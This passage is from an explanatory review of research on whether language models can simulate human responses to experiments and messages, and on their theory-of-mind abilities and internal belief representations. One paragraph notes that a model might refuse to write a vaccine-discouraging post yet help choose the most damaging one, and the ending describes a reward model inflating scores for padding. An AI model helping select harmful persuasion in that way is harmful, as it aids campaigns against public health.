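Selecting a prompt by its accuracy on individual answers would also have led to the wrong choice. Li and Ji compared several prompts using only the control group, as a researcher would have to before running an experiment. The prompt that best predicted individual answers gave the model six examples of how similar people in the same country had answered. When Li and Ji used it to predict effects, the error rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. Claude's error on the effects on tree planting, for example, rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. A second prompt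 followed an established theory of environmental behaviour, asking the model to infer a person's values first, then their beliefs and sense of obligation, and finally their answer. It reduced the error on effects in eight of the nine combinations but didn't consistently improve predictions of individual answers, so a researcher selecting on those predictions could easily have rejected it.

The accuracy of the answers was also little help in deciding which countries' results to trust, because the correlation between the two kinds of error across countries was only 0.10. Li and Ji found no consistent relationship in two further climate experiments, which had 20,785 participants in total.

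Part of the problem is that the models tied people's actions too closely to their beliefs. The correlation between belief in climate change and tree planting was only 0.11 among real participants, but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers, even though Li and Ji had asked about belief and action in separate runs. A simulation like this will tend to predict that a message that changes beliefs will also change behaviour. Among the real participants, how much an intervention changed beliefs was almost unrelated to how much it changed action (a correlation of −0.03).

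This can't be the whole explanation, since the theory-based prompt gave the best predictions of effects even though it raised the correlation between belief and action to 0.75. Li and Ji also told the model that behaviour usually changes less, and more slowly, than attitudes. This reduced the error on action by 2.06 points for the message about scientific consensus, but increased it by 8.05 points for an exercise on imagining one's future self. They conclude that the models fail to capture how a particular intervention leads to behaviour.

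Another test supports this conclusion. Li and Ji rewrote three of the interventions to argue the opposite. A system that understood the message should then predict a smaller or reversed effect. The model's estimates for belief and policy support generally changed in this direction. For example, reversing the message about scientific consensus reduced the model's overestimate of the effect on belief by 4.49 points. The estimates for tree planting changed in no consistent pattern, so the predicted effects on behaviour seem to have depended on something other than what the message argued.

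The regressions had an advantage over the language models, because Li and Ji had fitted them to human answers from the experiment, while the language models had to predict the effects without that information. The measured effects are also uncertain, since an average of only about 80 people per country received each intervention. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between two groups of 80 has a standard error of about 4 points, so even a perfect forecaster would appear to make sizeable errors. All three models were small and inexpensive, and all three experiments were about climate change. Vivalt's results suggest that larger and newer models do better, but she also used different experiments and asked for the effects directly, so the two studies don't show which of these differences matters most.

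### What a prompt leaves unstated

A simulation can also get an effect wrong because of how researchers word the prompt. In experiments on people, researchers usually don't tell participants what they are testing, so that participants don't adjust their behaviour to fit. Researchers who simulate experiments have copied this practice by describing only one condition in each prompt. Gui and Toubia (2023) argue in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that this creates a problem human experiments don't have.

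In one study, researchers varied the price of each of 40 supermarket products from zero to twice its normal level, in 11 steps. At each price they asked GPT-4o-mini 50 times whether a customer would buy the product, and they asked about 1,000 Americans similar questions. People chose to buy less often as the price rose, but the simulated customers chose to buy most often at intermediate prices. This pattern remained even without the price of zero, which is rare in real shops.

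Gui and Toubia then asked the model to fill in details that the prompt had left out. When the stated price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product, and a later expiry date. These inferences would be sensible in a real shop, because expensive products tend to have expensive competitors, but an experiment is supposed to change only the price.

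An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose people's chances of buying a packet of coffee depend on its price and on the price of a rival brand:

| | Rival costs $4 | Rival costs $6 |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee costs $4 | 50% buy | 80% buy |
| Coffee costs $6 | 20% buy | 50% buy |

If the rival costs $4 in half of all shops and $6 in the other half, raising the coffee's price from $4 to $6 reduces the share of people who buy it from 65% to 35%. Suppose a model's estimates match every number in this table, but it infers from each prompt that there is a 90% chance that the rival costs the same as the coffee. At $4 it predicts that 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 80% = 53% of people will buy, and at $6 it predicts 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 20% = 47%. It therefore predicts a fall of 6 points instead of 30, even though its estimates of how people respond are correct for every pair of prices.

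In Pearl's notation, the researchers wanted to estimate P(buy|do(price)), but their prompt led the LLM to estimate P(buy|price). A wrong effect in a simulation is therefore not always evidence that the LLM has an inaccurate model of people. A more capable LLM won't necessarily solve the problem, because it may be even better at inferring from a price what kind of shop the customer is in. Similarly, if a prompt contains a leaflet about air pollution, an LLM may infer that the reader lives in a polluted city, where support for the petrol tax is already high.

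One remedy is to specify more details. When Gui and Toubia described the simulated customers' demographics, the results improved, but the problem remained. They could also have stated the price of every competing product, but the prompt would then emphasize prices that many real shoppers never check.

They recommend telling the model about the experiment instead, including that the researchers are varying the price. This improved the results for every model they tested. Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, repeated the pricing task with four models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and found that explaining the design was enough to align the models' responses with people's. In two more complicated experiments, where participants had to work out what others knew or would do, the models also needed guidance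 on how to reason about the situation.

The pricing task is a fairly easy test of this remedy because economics textbooks explain that people buy less when prices rise. A model told that an experiment is about price could produce the right curve from that rule alone. There may be no such rule for a new public message, and describing the experiment could instead lead the model to predict what the researchers hope to find.

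### Testing messages on simulated audiences

Organisations often *pretest* a public message by trying several versions on a small audience before paying for a campaign. Simulating the audience makes pretesting much cheaper and faster, and Gui and Toubia name 11 firms that already offer customer research based on language models. Suppose a health agency has written 20 appeals for a flu vaccine and wants to know which will persuade the most people. How far the agency can rely on a simulation depends on what it wants to decide.

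The simulation is probably most useful for eliminating weak appeals. The survey experiments suggest that even GPT-4 could often rank messages correctly, at least when the messages differed substantially and the outcome was a survey answer. The agency's 20 appeals all concern the same vaccine, so ranking them is more like the task in the megastudies, where the correlations were lower.

Estimates of an effect's size are riskier, because the agency might use them to decide whether a campaign is worth its cost or how many people a proper trial needs. With a standard deviation of 25 points, an experiment needs about 625 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 4 points. Halving the effect quadruples the number needed, so detecting an effect of 2 points would take about 2,500 people in each group. If the simulation predicts 4 points when the real effect is 2, and the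 agency recruits only 625 people per group, it would have about a 29% chance of detecting the effect and might discard a message that works.

Predicting behaviour is a particular problem. The agency wants people to get vaccinated, not just to think well of vaccines. If its simulation ties action to belief as closely as Li and Ji's did, the appeal predicted to increase vaccination most may simply be the one that changes opinions most.

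Simulations can also mislead an agency about its audience. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) describes a test by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, in which simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal. The models were fairly recent and included GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 (Pew Research Center, *Appendix B*, 2026). Pew compared answers rather than the effects of messages, but if simulations also exaggerate group differences in those effects, an agency could pay for separate campaigns for young and old people who would have responded to the same one.

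People can use the same methods to find harmful messages. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. As Bickley points out, a model might refuse to write such a post but still help someone choose the most damaging one from a list.

### Checking a simulated experiment

Li and Ji recommend comparing predicted effects with those from real experiments wherever such experiments exist, since this is the most direct check. If nobody has tested the intervention, they suggest using experiments on similar interventions or running a small pilot with real people. If neither is possible, researchers can rewrite the message and check whether the predictions change sensibly, as Li and Ji did by reversing its argument. A simulation that fails this test is unreliable, but one that passes could still get the size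 of the effect wrong.

Hullman and colleagues distinguish three ways of using such evidence. In the first, researchers show that a simulation matches people in one setting and then rely on it in another. Hullman and colleagues think this can be useful for exploring ideas but not for confirming that an effect exists, because a good match in one setting doesn't rule out a systematic error in the next. Better training has the same limitation. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on individual answers from 210 past experiments, which brought their predictions for new studies 36% closer to the distributions of people's answers. This improved statistical realism, which in Li and Ji's study was a poor guide to accuracy on effects.

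The second approach is to use simulations only to decide what to test on people. The health agency could simulate all 20 appeals and run a real trial of the five that did best. If it also included two or three of the rejected appeals, it could find out whether the simulation was discarding good ones.

The third approach, *statistical calibration*, combines a large simulation with a smaller human experiment and uses the people to correct the simulation's error. In its simplest form, the estimated effect is

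simulated effect in the large sample + (real effect − simulated effect in the human sample).

Suppose the agency simulates 10,000 readers and finds an effect of 8 points. It also runs a randomised experiment on 500 real people and finds an effect of 3 points. A simulation of the same 500 people gives 7.5 points, which is 4.5 too high, so the corrected estimate for the audience is 8 − 4.5 = 3.5 points. If the 500 people are a random sample of the audience, this method is right on average however bad the simulation is, because the human data correct its systematic error.

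The quality of the simulation determines how much the agency gains over using the 500 people alone. In a simple version of the method, with unlimited simulated readers and the best possible weighting, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real answers within each group. With a correlation of 0.7, the 500 people would provide about as much information as 980 people without a simulation. With a correlation of about 0.20, which Peng and colleagues found for their digital twins, the 500 people would provide about as much information as 521.

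Without suitable weighting, poor predictions can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human data alone. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when each of several versions of this method improves precision. They also provide software to help researchers choose a version and divide a budget between real and simulated participants.

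## Whether models reason coherently about beliefs and desires

A leaflet about air quality can increase support for a petrol tax only by changing something in its readers' minds, such as their beliefs about the tax or how much they care about clean air. A language model that could reason from beliefs and desires to actions might therefore predict the effect of a message unlike any in its training data. Psychologists have studied this ability, called theory of mind, in children since the 1980s, mostly using stories in which a character has a false belief.

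### Sally's marble and the rules that find it

In the classic story, someone moves Sally's marble from the basket to the box while she is away, and a child is asked where she will look for it. The test is useful because Sally is mistaken, so the child has to separate her belief from the facts to answer correctly. If she had watched the move, a child who thought only about where the marble was would also say "box" and be right. Children begin to make this separation at about age four.

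A good test of theory of mind should meet two requirements, which Quesque and Rossetti set out in 2020. The character's mental state must differ from the test-taker's own, and no simpler process should be enough to pass. Sally's story meets the first requirement but not the second, as a few variations make clear:

| Version | Where Sally will look | "Where the marble is" | "Where she put it" | "Where she last saw it" |
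|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is away during the move | basket | box | basket | basket |
| She watches the move | box | box | basket | box |
| The containers are glass, and she sees the marble when she returns | box | box | basket | box |
| A friend phones to tell her about the move | box | box | basket | basket |

The last three columns give the answers of three simple rules, none of which mentions a belief. The rule "where she put it" passes the classic story and fails every variation. "Where she last saw it" fails only when Sally learns of the move without seeing it. A high score on the classic story is therefore weak evidence of how a test-taker reached the answer, and the pattern of errors across versions can be much better evidence.

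In February 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that recent OpenAI models passed many false-belief tasks, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language. The same month, Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to the tasks, such as making a container transparent, caused GPT-3.5 to fail. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared models with people on a wider range of tests. GPT-4 did about as well as people or better on several of them, including false-belief tasks, but had trouble recognising when a character had made a tactless remark by accident.

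More stories of this kind were unlikely to settle the argument. Muchovej and colleagues point out that psychologists designed these stories for children, so they had no reason to make sure the stories differed from everything in a language model's training data.

### Fruit in containers and films at a festival

Their alternative is to test whether a model's theory of mind, correct or not, is coherent, abstract and consistent.

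Muchovej and colleagues tested GPT-4o for coherence with a story about a character named Jason, who stands in the corner of a room next to a closed box. A covered basket is in the opposite corner, about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about the contents of each, and he likes either both fruits or only one of them. For each of the 243 combinations of beliefs, tastes and actual contents, they asked GPT-4o which container Jason would open and recorded the probability it gave to each answer.

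They compared these answers with those of several simple programs. The full program takes account of Jason's beliefs, his tastes and the effort of walking, while each of the others leaves something out. In the full program, Jason crosses the room only if he thinks the box holds nothing he likes and the basket holds something he does. His choice doesn't depend on the actual contents, so only the 27 combinations of beliefs and tastes matter. If he dislikes oranges, he must believe the box holds only oranges and the basket holds apples or a mixture, which gives two combinations. There are two more if he dislikes apples and none if he likes both. In the other 23, or 85%, he opens the box.

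A program that always answers "box" therefore agrees with the full program 85% of the time. GPT-4o's answers matched the full program better than they matched this simpler one, so it must have predicted the long walk in at least some of the right cases. On this evidence, it might have a coherent theory.

The researchers then moved Jason to a foreign film festival, where he doesn't speak the language. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and each lasts two hours, so he can't see both. The films are action films, romances or a mixture. Every fruit scenario has an exact counterpart:

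| | Containers | Festival |
|---|---|---|
| Jason's tastes | likes apples, dislikes oranges | likes action, dislikes romance |
| Belief about the easier option | the box holds only oranges | the film in 5 minutes is a romance |
| Belief about the other option | the basket holds only apples | the film in 90 minutes is an action film |
| Full program's prediction | he walks to the basket | he waits for the later film |

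If GPT-4o gives the basket a probability of 80%, it should also give the later film a high probability. A mistaken theory could pass this test. For example, a theory that people always avoid effort would predict the box and the earlier film, and both predictions would be wrong for the same reason.

GPT-4o's predictions about fruit and films had a correlation of only 0.48, so one set accounted for about 23% of the variation in the other. At the festival, its predictions still matched the full program best, but less closely, and the next best match was a program that ignores Jason's beliefs.

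Waiting another 85 minutes is a greater sacrifice than walking 50 steps, so a sensible forecaster might expect some people to sit through a romance instead. This would mainly lower the probability of the later film across all scenarios. The scenarios that favour the basket most strongly should still have counterparts that favour the later film most strongly, so the correlation would remain fairly high unless hardly anyone was expected to wait.

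Muchovej and colleagues also reversed the task. They told GPT-4o what Jason did and asked it to infer what he believed, what he liked, or both. Its inferences about beliefs carried over well from fruit to films, with a correlation of 0.78. Its inferences about desires hardly carried over (0.18). When it inferred both at once, the correlation was 0.39.

The result for desires may make GPT-4o look worse than it is. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a taste given an action depends on two things:

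P(taste | action) ∝ P(action | taste) × P(taste).

The last term is how common the taste was to begin with. Disliking romantic films is more common than disliking oranges, which few people do. If Jason opens a box that he believes holds both fruits, his choice doesn't show which he prefers. A forecaster then has to rely on what people usually like, so even a perfectly abstract theory would give different answers for fruit and for films. How common a taste is can't explain why the predictions of Jason's actions differed, because those prompts stated his tastes.

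The last study tested whether GPT-4o's inferences were consistent with its own predictions within a single setting. Suppose Jason believes that the box holds only oranges and the basket only apples. GPT-4o predicts a 90% chance that he goes to the basket if he dislikes oranges, and a 10% chance if he likes both fruits. It is then told that he went to the basket. If the two tastes were equally likely beforehand, the chance that he dislikes oranges is now 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. If GPT-4o instead estimates 50%, its inference seems to contradict its predictions.

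However, GPT-4o may have assumed that only 10% of people dislike oranges. The chance is then (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%, and there is no contradiction. The researchers therefore added a more lenient check that avoids this problem. They gave GPT-4o's inference back to it as a fact about Jason and checked whether it predicted the action he had taken. If GPT-4o infers that Jason likes both fruits, but predicts that someone who likes both would open the box, its inference doesn't explain why he walked to the basket.

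GPT-4o fell short on both checks, with fruit and with films. This counts against a more modest possibility that Muchovej and colleagues had considered, that the model has a separate small theory for each setting, because even a small theory of fruit and containers should be internally consistent.

All of this evidence comes from one model, a version of GPT-4o released in May 2024 and tested that November. The researchers expected other models to do no better, partly because of the taxi-map experiments, but those experiments used small networks trained on routes. The researchers also didn't give people the same consistency checks. Perfect consistency is a reasonable requirement for a theory, but most people may not achieve it. Maria, for example, might well predict that her brother would drive across town for cheaper petrol, then fail to think of the price when she sees him do it.

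### Do reasoning models do better?

GPT-4o usually answers at once, but developers have since trained *reasoning models*, which write out intermediate steps first. These models have little trouble with the classic false-belief story. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn tested Claude, GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini on three versions of it, and all four models passed. Grok-3-mini made the only mistake on a harder variant about what one character thinks another believes.

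The researchers then wrote 14 new stories based on Ullman's alterations, two for each of seven kinds of change, since the models might have seen his originals in training. On ten of the stories, Claude scored 10 out of 10 when it reasoned first and 7 out of 10 when it didn't (calculated from the published scores).

Every model did poorly on the other four stories. In two of them the container was see-through, and in two the object lay *on* something rather than inside it. GPT-5 earned half marks on the see-through pair, and every other score was zero. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu should see the flower as soon as he comes home. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude called this a "classic false belief task" and concluded, "He will look for it where he left it." That answer follows the rule "where she put it" from the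 table above, which is wrong for this story.

De Haan and colleagues offer the more charitable interpretation that people solve these stories by picturing the room, while a system that has only text has to work out in several steps that an object on a suitcase is in plain view. If they are right, adding the sentence "Adu sees the flower as he comes in" should correct the answer. If Claude still chose the chest, it would be following the rule.

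De Haan and colleagues also found signs of an ability that models have but don't use reliably. In another story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" himself, and then reads the label. With reasoning switched off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer, explaining that Jake had packed the box and written the false label. The researchers conclude that reasoning makes models more likely to produce answers they were already capable of giving. The study's scores are rough because it used only two stories for each kind of change.

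A larger set of results suggests that some reasoning models had learned to expect false beliefs. Kim and colleagues (2025) tested models on reworded stories like Sally's, some about characters with false beliefs and some about characters with true ones. These are a few of the scores that de Haan and colleagues reproduce:

| Model | False-belief questions | True-belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
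| DeepSeek R1 | 77% | 59.5% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 36% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

GPT-4o's errors resemble those of the rule "where the marble is", and o1-preview's resemble those of "where she put it". When o3-mini reasoned for longer, it became almost perfect on false beliefs and much worse on true ones, as would be expected if it increasingly treated every story as a trick. Someone who saw only the false-belief scores would think that longer reasoning had solved the problem. But the full version of o1 improved on true beliefs as it reasoned for longer, from 37% to 49%, and remained nearly perfect on false ones.

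*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models with four models that answer directly. The reasoning models did better on a broad test of beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions, but slightly worse on questions about conversations. Results were mixed on HiToM, a set of stories with deceptive characters and questions such as where Anna thinks Ben thinks Carla will look. On HiToM, OpenAI's o3 scored 84% with the least reasoning and 69% with the most.

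Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning about minds tends to collapse, but part of this may simply be due to their limit on answer length. They capped answers at 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, and DeepSeek R1's errors on HiToM clustered at lengths of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly where such a limit would fall. Some of those answers may have been wrong only because the model ran out of space. This would also fit their finding that Alibaba's Qwen models often did better when the researchers stopped their reasoning early and made them answer.

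A different explanation is the multiple-choice format. Several reasoning models, including R1, improved markedly on HiToM when Gong and colleagues removed the answer options. The researchers judge from the written reasoning that the models had been looking for the best-fitting option instead of working out what each character knew.

### Playing against an opponent

In a game, a player has to act on a guess about the opponent's mind, not just describe a character's mind as in a story. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, used repeated rock-paper-scissors, replacing the three names with neutral letters when language models played. Suppose a player has often chosen rock. An opponent who notices this will expect rock and choose paper. A player who anticipates that will switch to scissors, and an opponent who thinks one step further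 will choose rock.

The researchers programmed three opponents. The simplest didn't reason about the player. The second predicted the player's choices, and the third also considered how the player would predict its own choices. To beat any of them consistently, a player should think exactly one step further than the opponent.

GPT-5 won more points than people against all three opponents, and it did best against the most sophisticated one. As the opponents became more sophisticated, people's scores fell slightly and those of DeepSeek's chat model fell sharply. The researchers fitted a formula to each player's choices to estimate how many steps ahead the player was thinking. By this estimate, GPT-5 adjusted correctly to every opponent. People and DeepSeek's model adjusted well to the simplest opponent, partly to the second, and not to the third.

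In a second game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, without any special instructions. GPT-4.1 earned much less than people at first, but caught up when the researchers asked it to predict the employer's move before choosing its own. GPT-4.1 could therefore make useful predictions about its opponent, but didn't act on them until it was asked to make them.

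The comparison was not entirely fair to people, who had to remember earlier rounds and had three seconds to choose in rock-paper-scissors, while the language models received a list of the last ten rounds and had no time limit. The estimates of players' thinking are less certain than their scores. The researchers had to leave out 45% of rounds because the formula gave no clear estimate of the player's belief about the opponent, and players who adjusted correctly more often did not score reliably higher. Sohail and colleagues add that a formula fitted to choices can't show how a model produced them.

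Even so, the scores are hard to reconcile with the view that language models can only recite answers to familiar stories. The opponents reacted to each move, so GPT-5 couldn't have memorised what they would do. But the rules state the opponent's goal, which never changes, so a player only has to work out what the opponent expects. The game doesn't test whether a model can infer desires, which GPT-4o had the most trouble carrying over from fruit to films.

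### Judging what other people know and want

Wu and colleagues compared 50 models with people on COGGYM, a collection of experiments that includes tasks in which people infer beliefs and desires from someone's actions. Some of the models' worst errors were on questions of this kind. In one picture, pirates land on an island and walk straight to where they start digging, passing close to a map without picking it up. People concluded that the pirates already knew where the treasure was, rating their knowledge at 82 out of 100 on average. Claude Opus 4.7 gave an average rating of 28, and GPT-5.2 gave 36.

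In its explanation, GPT-5.2 wrote that the pirates had made a detour to fetch the map. It seems to have misread the picture, but its conclusion would be reasonable if they had really made a detour. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 80 to 85 in runs where it described the scene correctly, and 20 to 30 in others. This suggests that its main problem was also in reading the picture rather than in reasoning about what the pirates knew.

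Wu and colleagues chose this example because the models did so badly on it, so it isn't typical. They also repeated 15 experiments with new participants, including one from the same paper as the pirate example. In that experiment, Gemini's average judgements accounted for 84% of the variation in the original participants' averages, and the new participants' averages accounted for 89%. In an experiment from a 2020 paper on how people explain actions by costs and rewards, the figures were 81% for Gemini and 80% for the new participants. The full program that Muchovej and colleagues compared with GPT-4o comes from the same theory.

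On some tasks that require inferring mental states from actions, a recent model's average judgements agree with people's about as closely as another group of people's do. But in a different experiment by the same lead researcher, the figures were 35% for Gemini and 77% for the new participants. Wu and colleagues found such differences within every topic, and sometimes within a single paper. They conclude that an experiment's design predicts a model's performance better than its topic does.

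Newer models do not always match people more closely. Across all the text experiments, which cover much more than theory of mind, GPT-4o's averages accounted for 52% of the variation in people's averages, and GPT-5.2's accounted for 51%.

Current models now largely pass the classic false-belief task and handle many of the small alterations that GPT-3.5 failed, and one of them played a strategic game better than people. But de Haan and colleagues still found some alterations that every reasoning model they tested failed, and performance still varies widely between tasks. GPT-4o's most serious failures were that its predictions didn't carry over to an equivalent setting and didn't fit its own inferences. None of the later studies tests for these failures, because each one scores a model's answers separately instead of comparing them with its answers to related questions. A model could therefore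 do well in all of these studies without having a single theory behind its answers.

### Beliefs inside the network

Another way to look for a theory is to examine a network's internal activity. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) did this with Mistral-7B, a small open model, in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. The researchers followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". If Noor missed the swap, the statement is false, but she believes it.

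They then trained probes on the network's *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. For each head, a probe multiplies the numbers that make up its activity by fitted weights, adds them up, and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

where x is the head's activity, w the weights and b a constant. One set of probes had to tell whether the statement was true in fact, and another whether Noor would think it true.

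Many heads carried information about the facts. Most heads carried none about Noor's belief, but the probes on a group of heads in the middle of the network identified her belief more than 80% of the time. Some heads carried information about both.

Nevertheless, when the researchers asked Mistral what a character believed, giving it two options, it was right 95% of the time if the character had seen the change but only 33% of the time if the character hadn't, which is worse than guessing. Its answers mostly matched what was true in the story, even though the network contained information about the character's belief.

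To find out whether the network uses this information, Zhu and colleagues changed the activity of the most informative heads while the model was answering. They pushed it in the directions that the probes had found, and in random directions for comparison:

| Change to the activity | Character saw the change | Character didn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% right | 33% right |
| In a random direction | 97% | 33% |
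| Towards "true for the character" | 96% | 30% |
| Away from "true in fact" | 84% | 49% |
| Towards "true for the character but false in fact" | 85% | 66% |

The random change made almost no difference, so the improvement in the bottom row didn't come from simply disturbing the network. In the third row, a probe could read the character's belief from the direction, but pushing the network's activity along that direction didn't help the model answer. Only the directions that also involved the facts had much effect.

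The change in the bottom row might only have made the model favour whichever answer was false in fact, which would raise its accuracy when the character is mistaken and lower it when the character is right. The published figures can be used to check this, because a program that ignores whether Noor saw the swap says "almond" equally often in both versions, so its two accuracy rates must add up to 100%. Mistral's rates add up to 128% without any change and 151% with the change in the bottom row. The model had therefore become better at telling the two versions apart, as well as more willing to give the answer that was false in fact.

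For the study's other two tasks, the same sum rose only from 122% to 129% when the model had to predict what the character would do, and fell from 113% to 105% when it had to infer a belief from an action. The representation seems to have helped the model with stating beliefs much more than with reasoning from beliefs to actions or from actions to beliefs. The stronger models of the time had a similar weakness. When the character was mistaken, GPT-4 stated the belief correctly in 98% of stories, predicted the action in 81%, and inferred the belief from the action in 53%. In Kim and colleagues' later results, all the models scored above 93% on a corrected version of this benchmark.

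Later work has found similar representations in other models. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that probes could read characters' beliefs from many attention heads of a model that processes video as well as text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a follow-up that extended Zhu and colleagues' study to several families of models. Representations of beliefs were more accurate in larger models and in those with post-training. The representation of the facts was fairly stable, but the representation of what other people believed shifted with the wording of the prompt, even when the change should have made no difference. The unreliability that de Haan and colleagues saw in models' answers may therefore begin in the representations themselves.

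### Tracing who believes what

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) went beyond representations and traced more of the steps by which a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 tracks beliefs. In the paper's stories, two characters each change the state of an object, such as by filling a bottle or a cup, and may or may not see what the other does.

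As the network processes a story, it internally labels each character, object and state as first, second and so on. It stores the labels for a character and an object with the label for the corresponding state. To answer a question about what a character believes about a bottle, the network uses the labels for that character and the bottle to find the state, then retrieves the word for it. If the story includes a statement that one character can see another, a further label links the two, so that the network can add what the second character did to what the first one knows. The researchers tested these steps by altering the labels inside the network and checking whether the answer changed as predicted.

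This goes well beyond the rule "where she put it", because the answer depends on who could see what. It is also quite specialised, since it tracks which character goes with which state but not what anyone wants or how far they would walk to get it.

Networks also represent the person they are talking to. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues trained probes to read a Llama 2 chatbot's estimates of its user's age, gender, education and social class from the network's activity. Altering these estimates changed the chatbot's answers, so the network was using them. If Maria mentions her children and her hospital shifts, a chatbot may estimate her age and education and adjust its answers accordingly. This can make a reply seem perceptive, but these traits are a poor substitute for knowing her beliefs. The digital twins given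 only demographic facts could hardly tell one person's answers from another's.

A model can have a real mechanism for tracking beliefs and still behave incoherently, because different questions may depend on different parts of the network. For example, one part might record who saw what and work equally well for milk, marbles and films, while inferences about what people like might depend on separate associations for fruit and for films. The model's inferences about beliefs would then generalise across settings, but its inferences about desires would not, which is the pattern Muchovej and colleagues found in GPT-4o. Nobody outside OpenAI can examine GPT-4o's internal activity to see whether this is the reason.

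Researchers could test the idea on an open model by combining the two methods. They would find the representation of Jason's belief about the box, change it from "only oranges" to "only apples", and check whether the model then predicts that he stays where he is. They would make the corresponding change in the film festival scenario, then repeat the test in both settings with the representation of his tastes. If one representation of belief controlled the predictions in both settings, but desires were represented separately in each, the model would have a general way of tracking beliefs without a general theory of how beliefs and desires produce actions.

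## Why training can favour features that are not causes

During pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, the penalty depends only on how much probability the model assigned to each actual next token. Training therefore rewards any feature that lowers the average penalty, whether it causes people to write what they do or is only correlated with the cause. A model with one set of associations about fruit and another about films could predict most text as well as a model with a general theory of desire.

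The cause is often in the data too, but a proxy can still improve a model's predictions if the cause is hard to measure. In the charity's records, length adds nothing to a prediction once relevance is known. But relevance is hard to measure because it depends on what each reader cares about, while length is easy to count. Suppose a program classifies relevance correctly 80% of the time. It labels 64 of the 80 relevant long messages as relevant, along with 4 of the 20 irrelevant long ones, so 94% of the long messages with that label are relevant. It also labels 16 of the 20 relevant short messages and 16 of the 80 irrelevant short ones as relevant, so only 50% of the short messages with that label are relevant. The long messages labelled relevant therefore persuade 48% of the time and the short ones 30%, so length still helps predict which messages will persuade.

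Length still has no effect on readers, but the program predicts better if it also counts words, as long as its estimate of relevance is imperfect. People's beliefs and desires are usually harder to infer from text than the relevance of a message, so proxies are even more useful in a model of people.

### What people write down

Text is also a selective record of what people do. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) connects this to the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, the conversational rule that people don't usually state the obvious. For example, few writers mention that a banana is yellow. The resulting distortion, called *reporting bias*, affects events as well as colours. According to *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022), likely events are under-represented in text and unlikely ones over-represented, while impossible events hardly appear. Models therefore correctly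 treat impossible events as improbable, but are less reliable at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

An invented example shows how large this bias could be. Suppose 10,000 families discuss the petrol tax and 500 of them quarrel. If 40% of the quarrelling families post about it online, but only 1% of the others do, there will be 200 posts about quarrels and 95 about calm discussions. A model that predicts these posts perfectly will give a quarrel a probability of 68%, although only 5% of the families quarrelled.

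In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked models such as PaLM and GPT-3 for the typical colours of objects, and concluded that very large models can overcome certain kinds of reporting bias. The bias also affects people. Blind people's beliefs about animals' colours reflect the patchy information in what sighted people say.

Colours are a favourable case because people have written down that bananas are yellow. Many facts about why people act are never written down. Maria's brother may post that he opposes the petrol tax because the government wastes money, although his fuel bill matters more to him. If many drivers do the same, complaints about waste will predict well what opponents of the tax write next. A model that treated the complaints as the drivers' real reasons would predict that an audit of public spending would win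 these drivers over and that a fuel rebate would do little.

People also edit mistakes out of what they publish. Recipe writers rarely mention their failed attempts, and someone explaining a bet may describe a calculation they made only afterwards. Training on such text could lead models to predict that people will act more rationally than they do, as GPT-4o did in its forecasts of gambles. However, base models were trained on the same edited text and still predict people better than assistants do, so post-training is probably the more important cause of that error.

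### What optimisation does to a flawed score

Post-training rewards a model for giving correct answers in mathematics, even where most people would get them wrong, and for writing conversational replies that raters prefer to read, which may be quite unlike anything they would write themselves. Neither reward is for matching what a person would do, so post-training can make a model a better assistant while making it worse at predicting people.

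The second target has a further problem, because the reward model only estimates what raters prefer. Let v be the true value of an answer, and let f be a feature with no value of its own, such as padding. Suppose the reward model gives the score

s = v + b·f,

where b is the weight it mistakenly puts on the feature. The average gap between score and value is then b times the average of f. If optimisation raises f, the gap grows.

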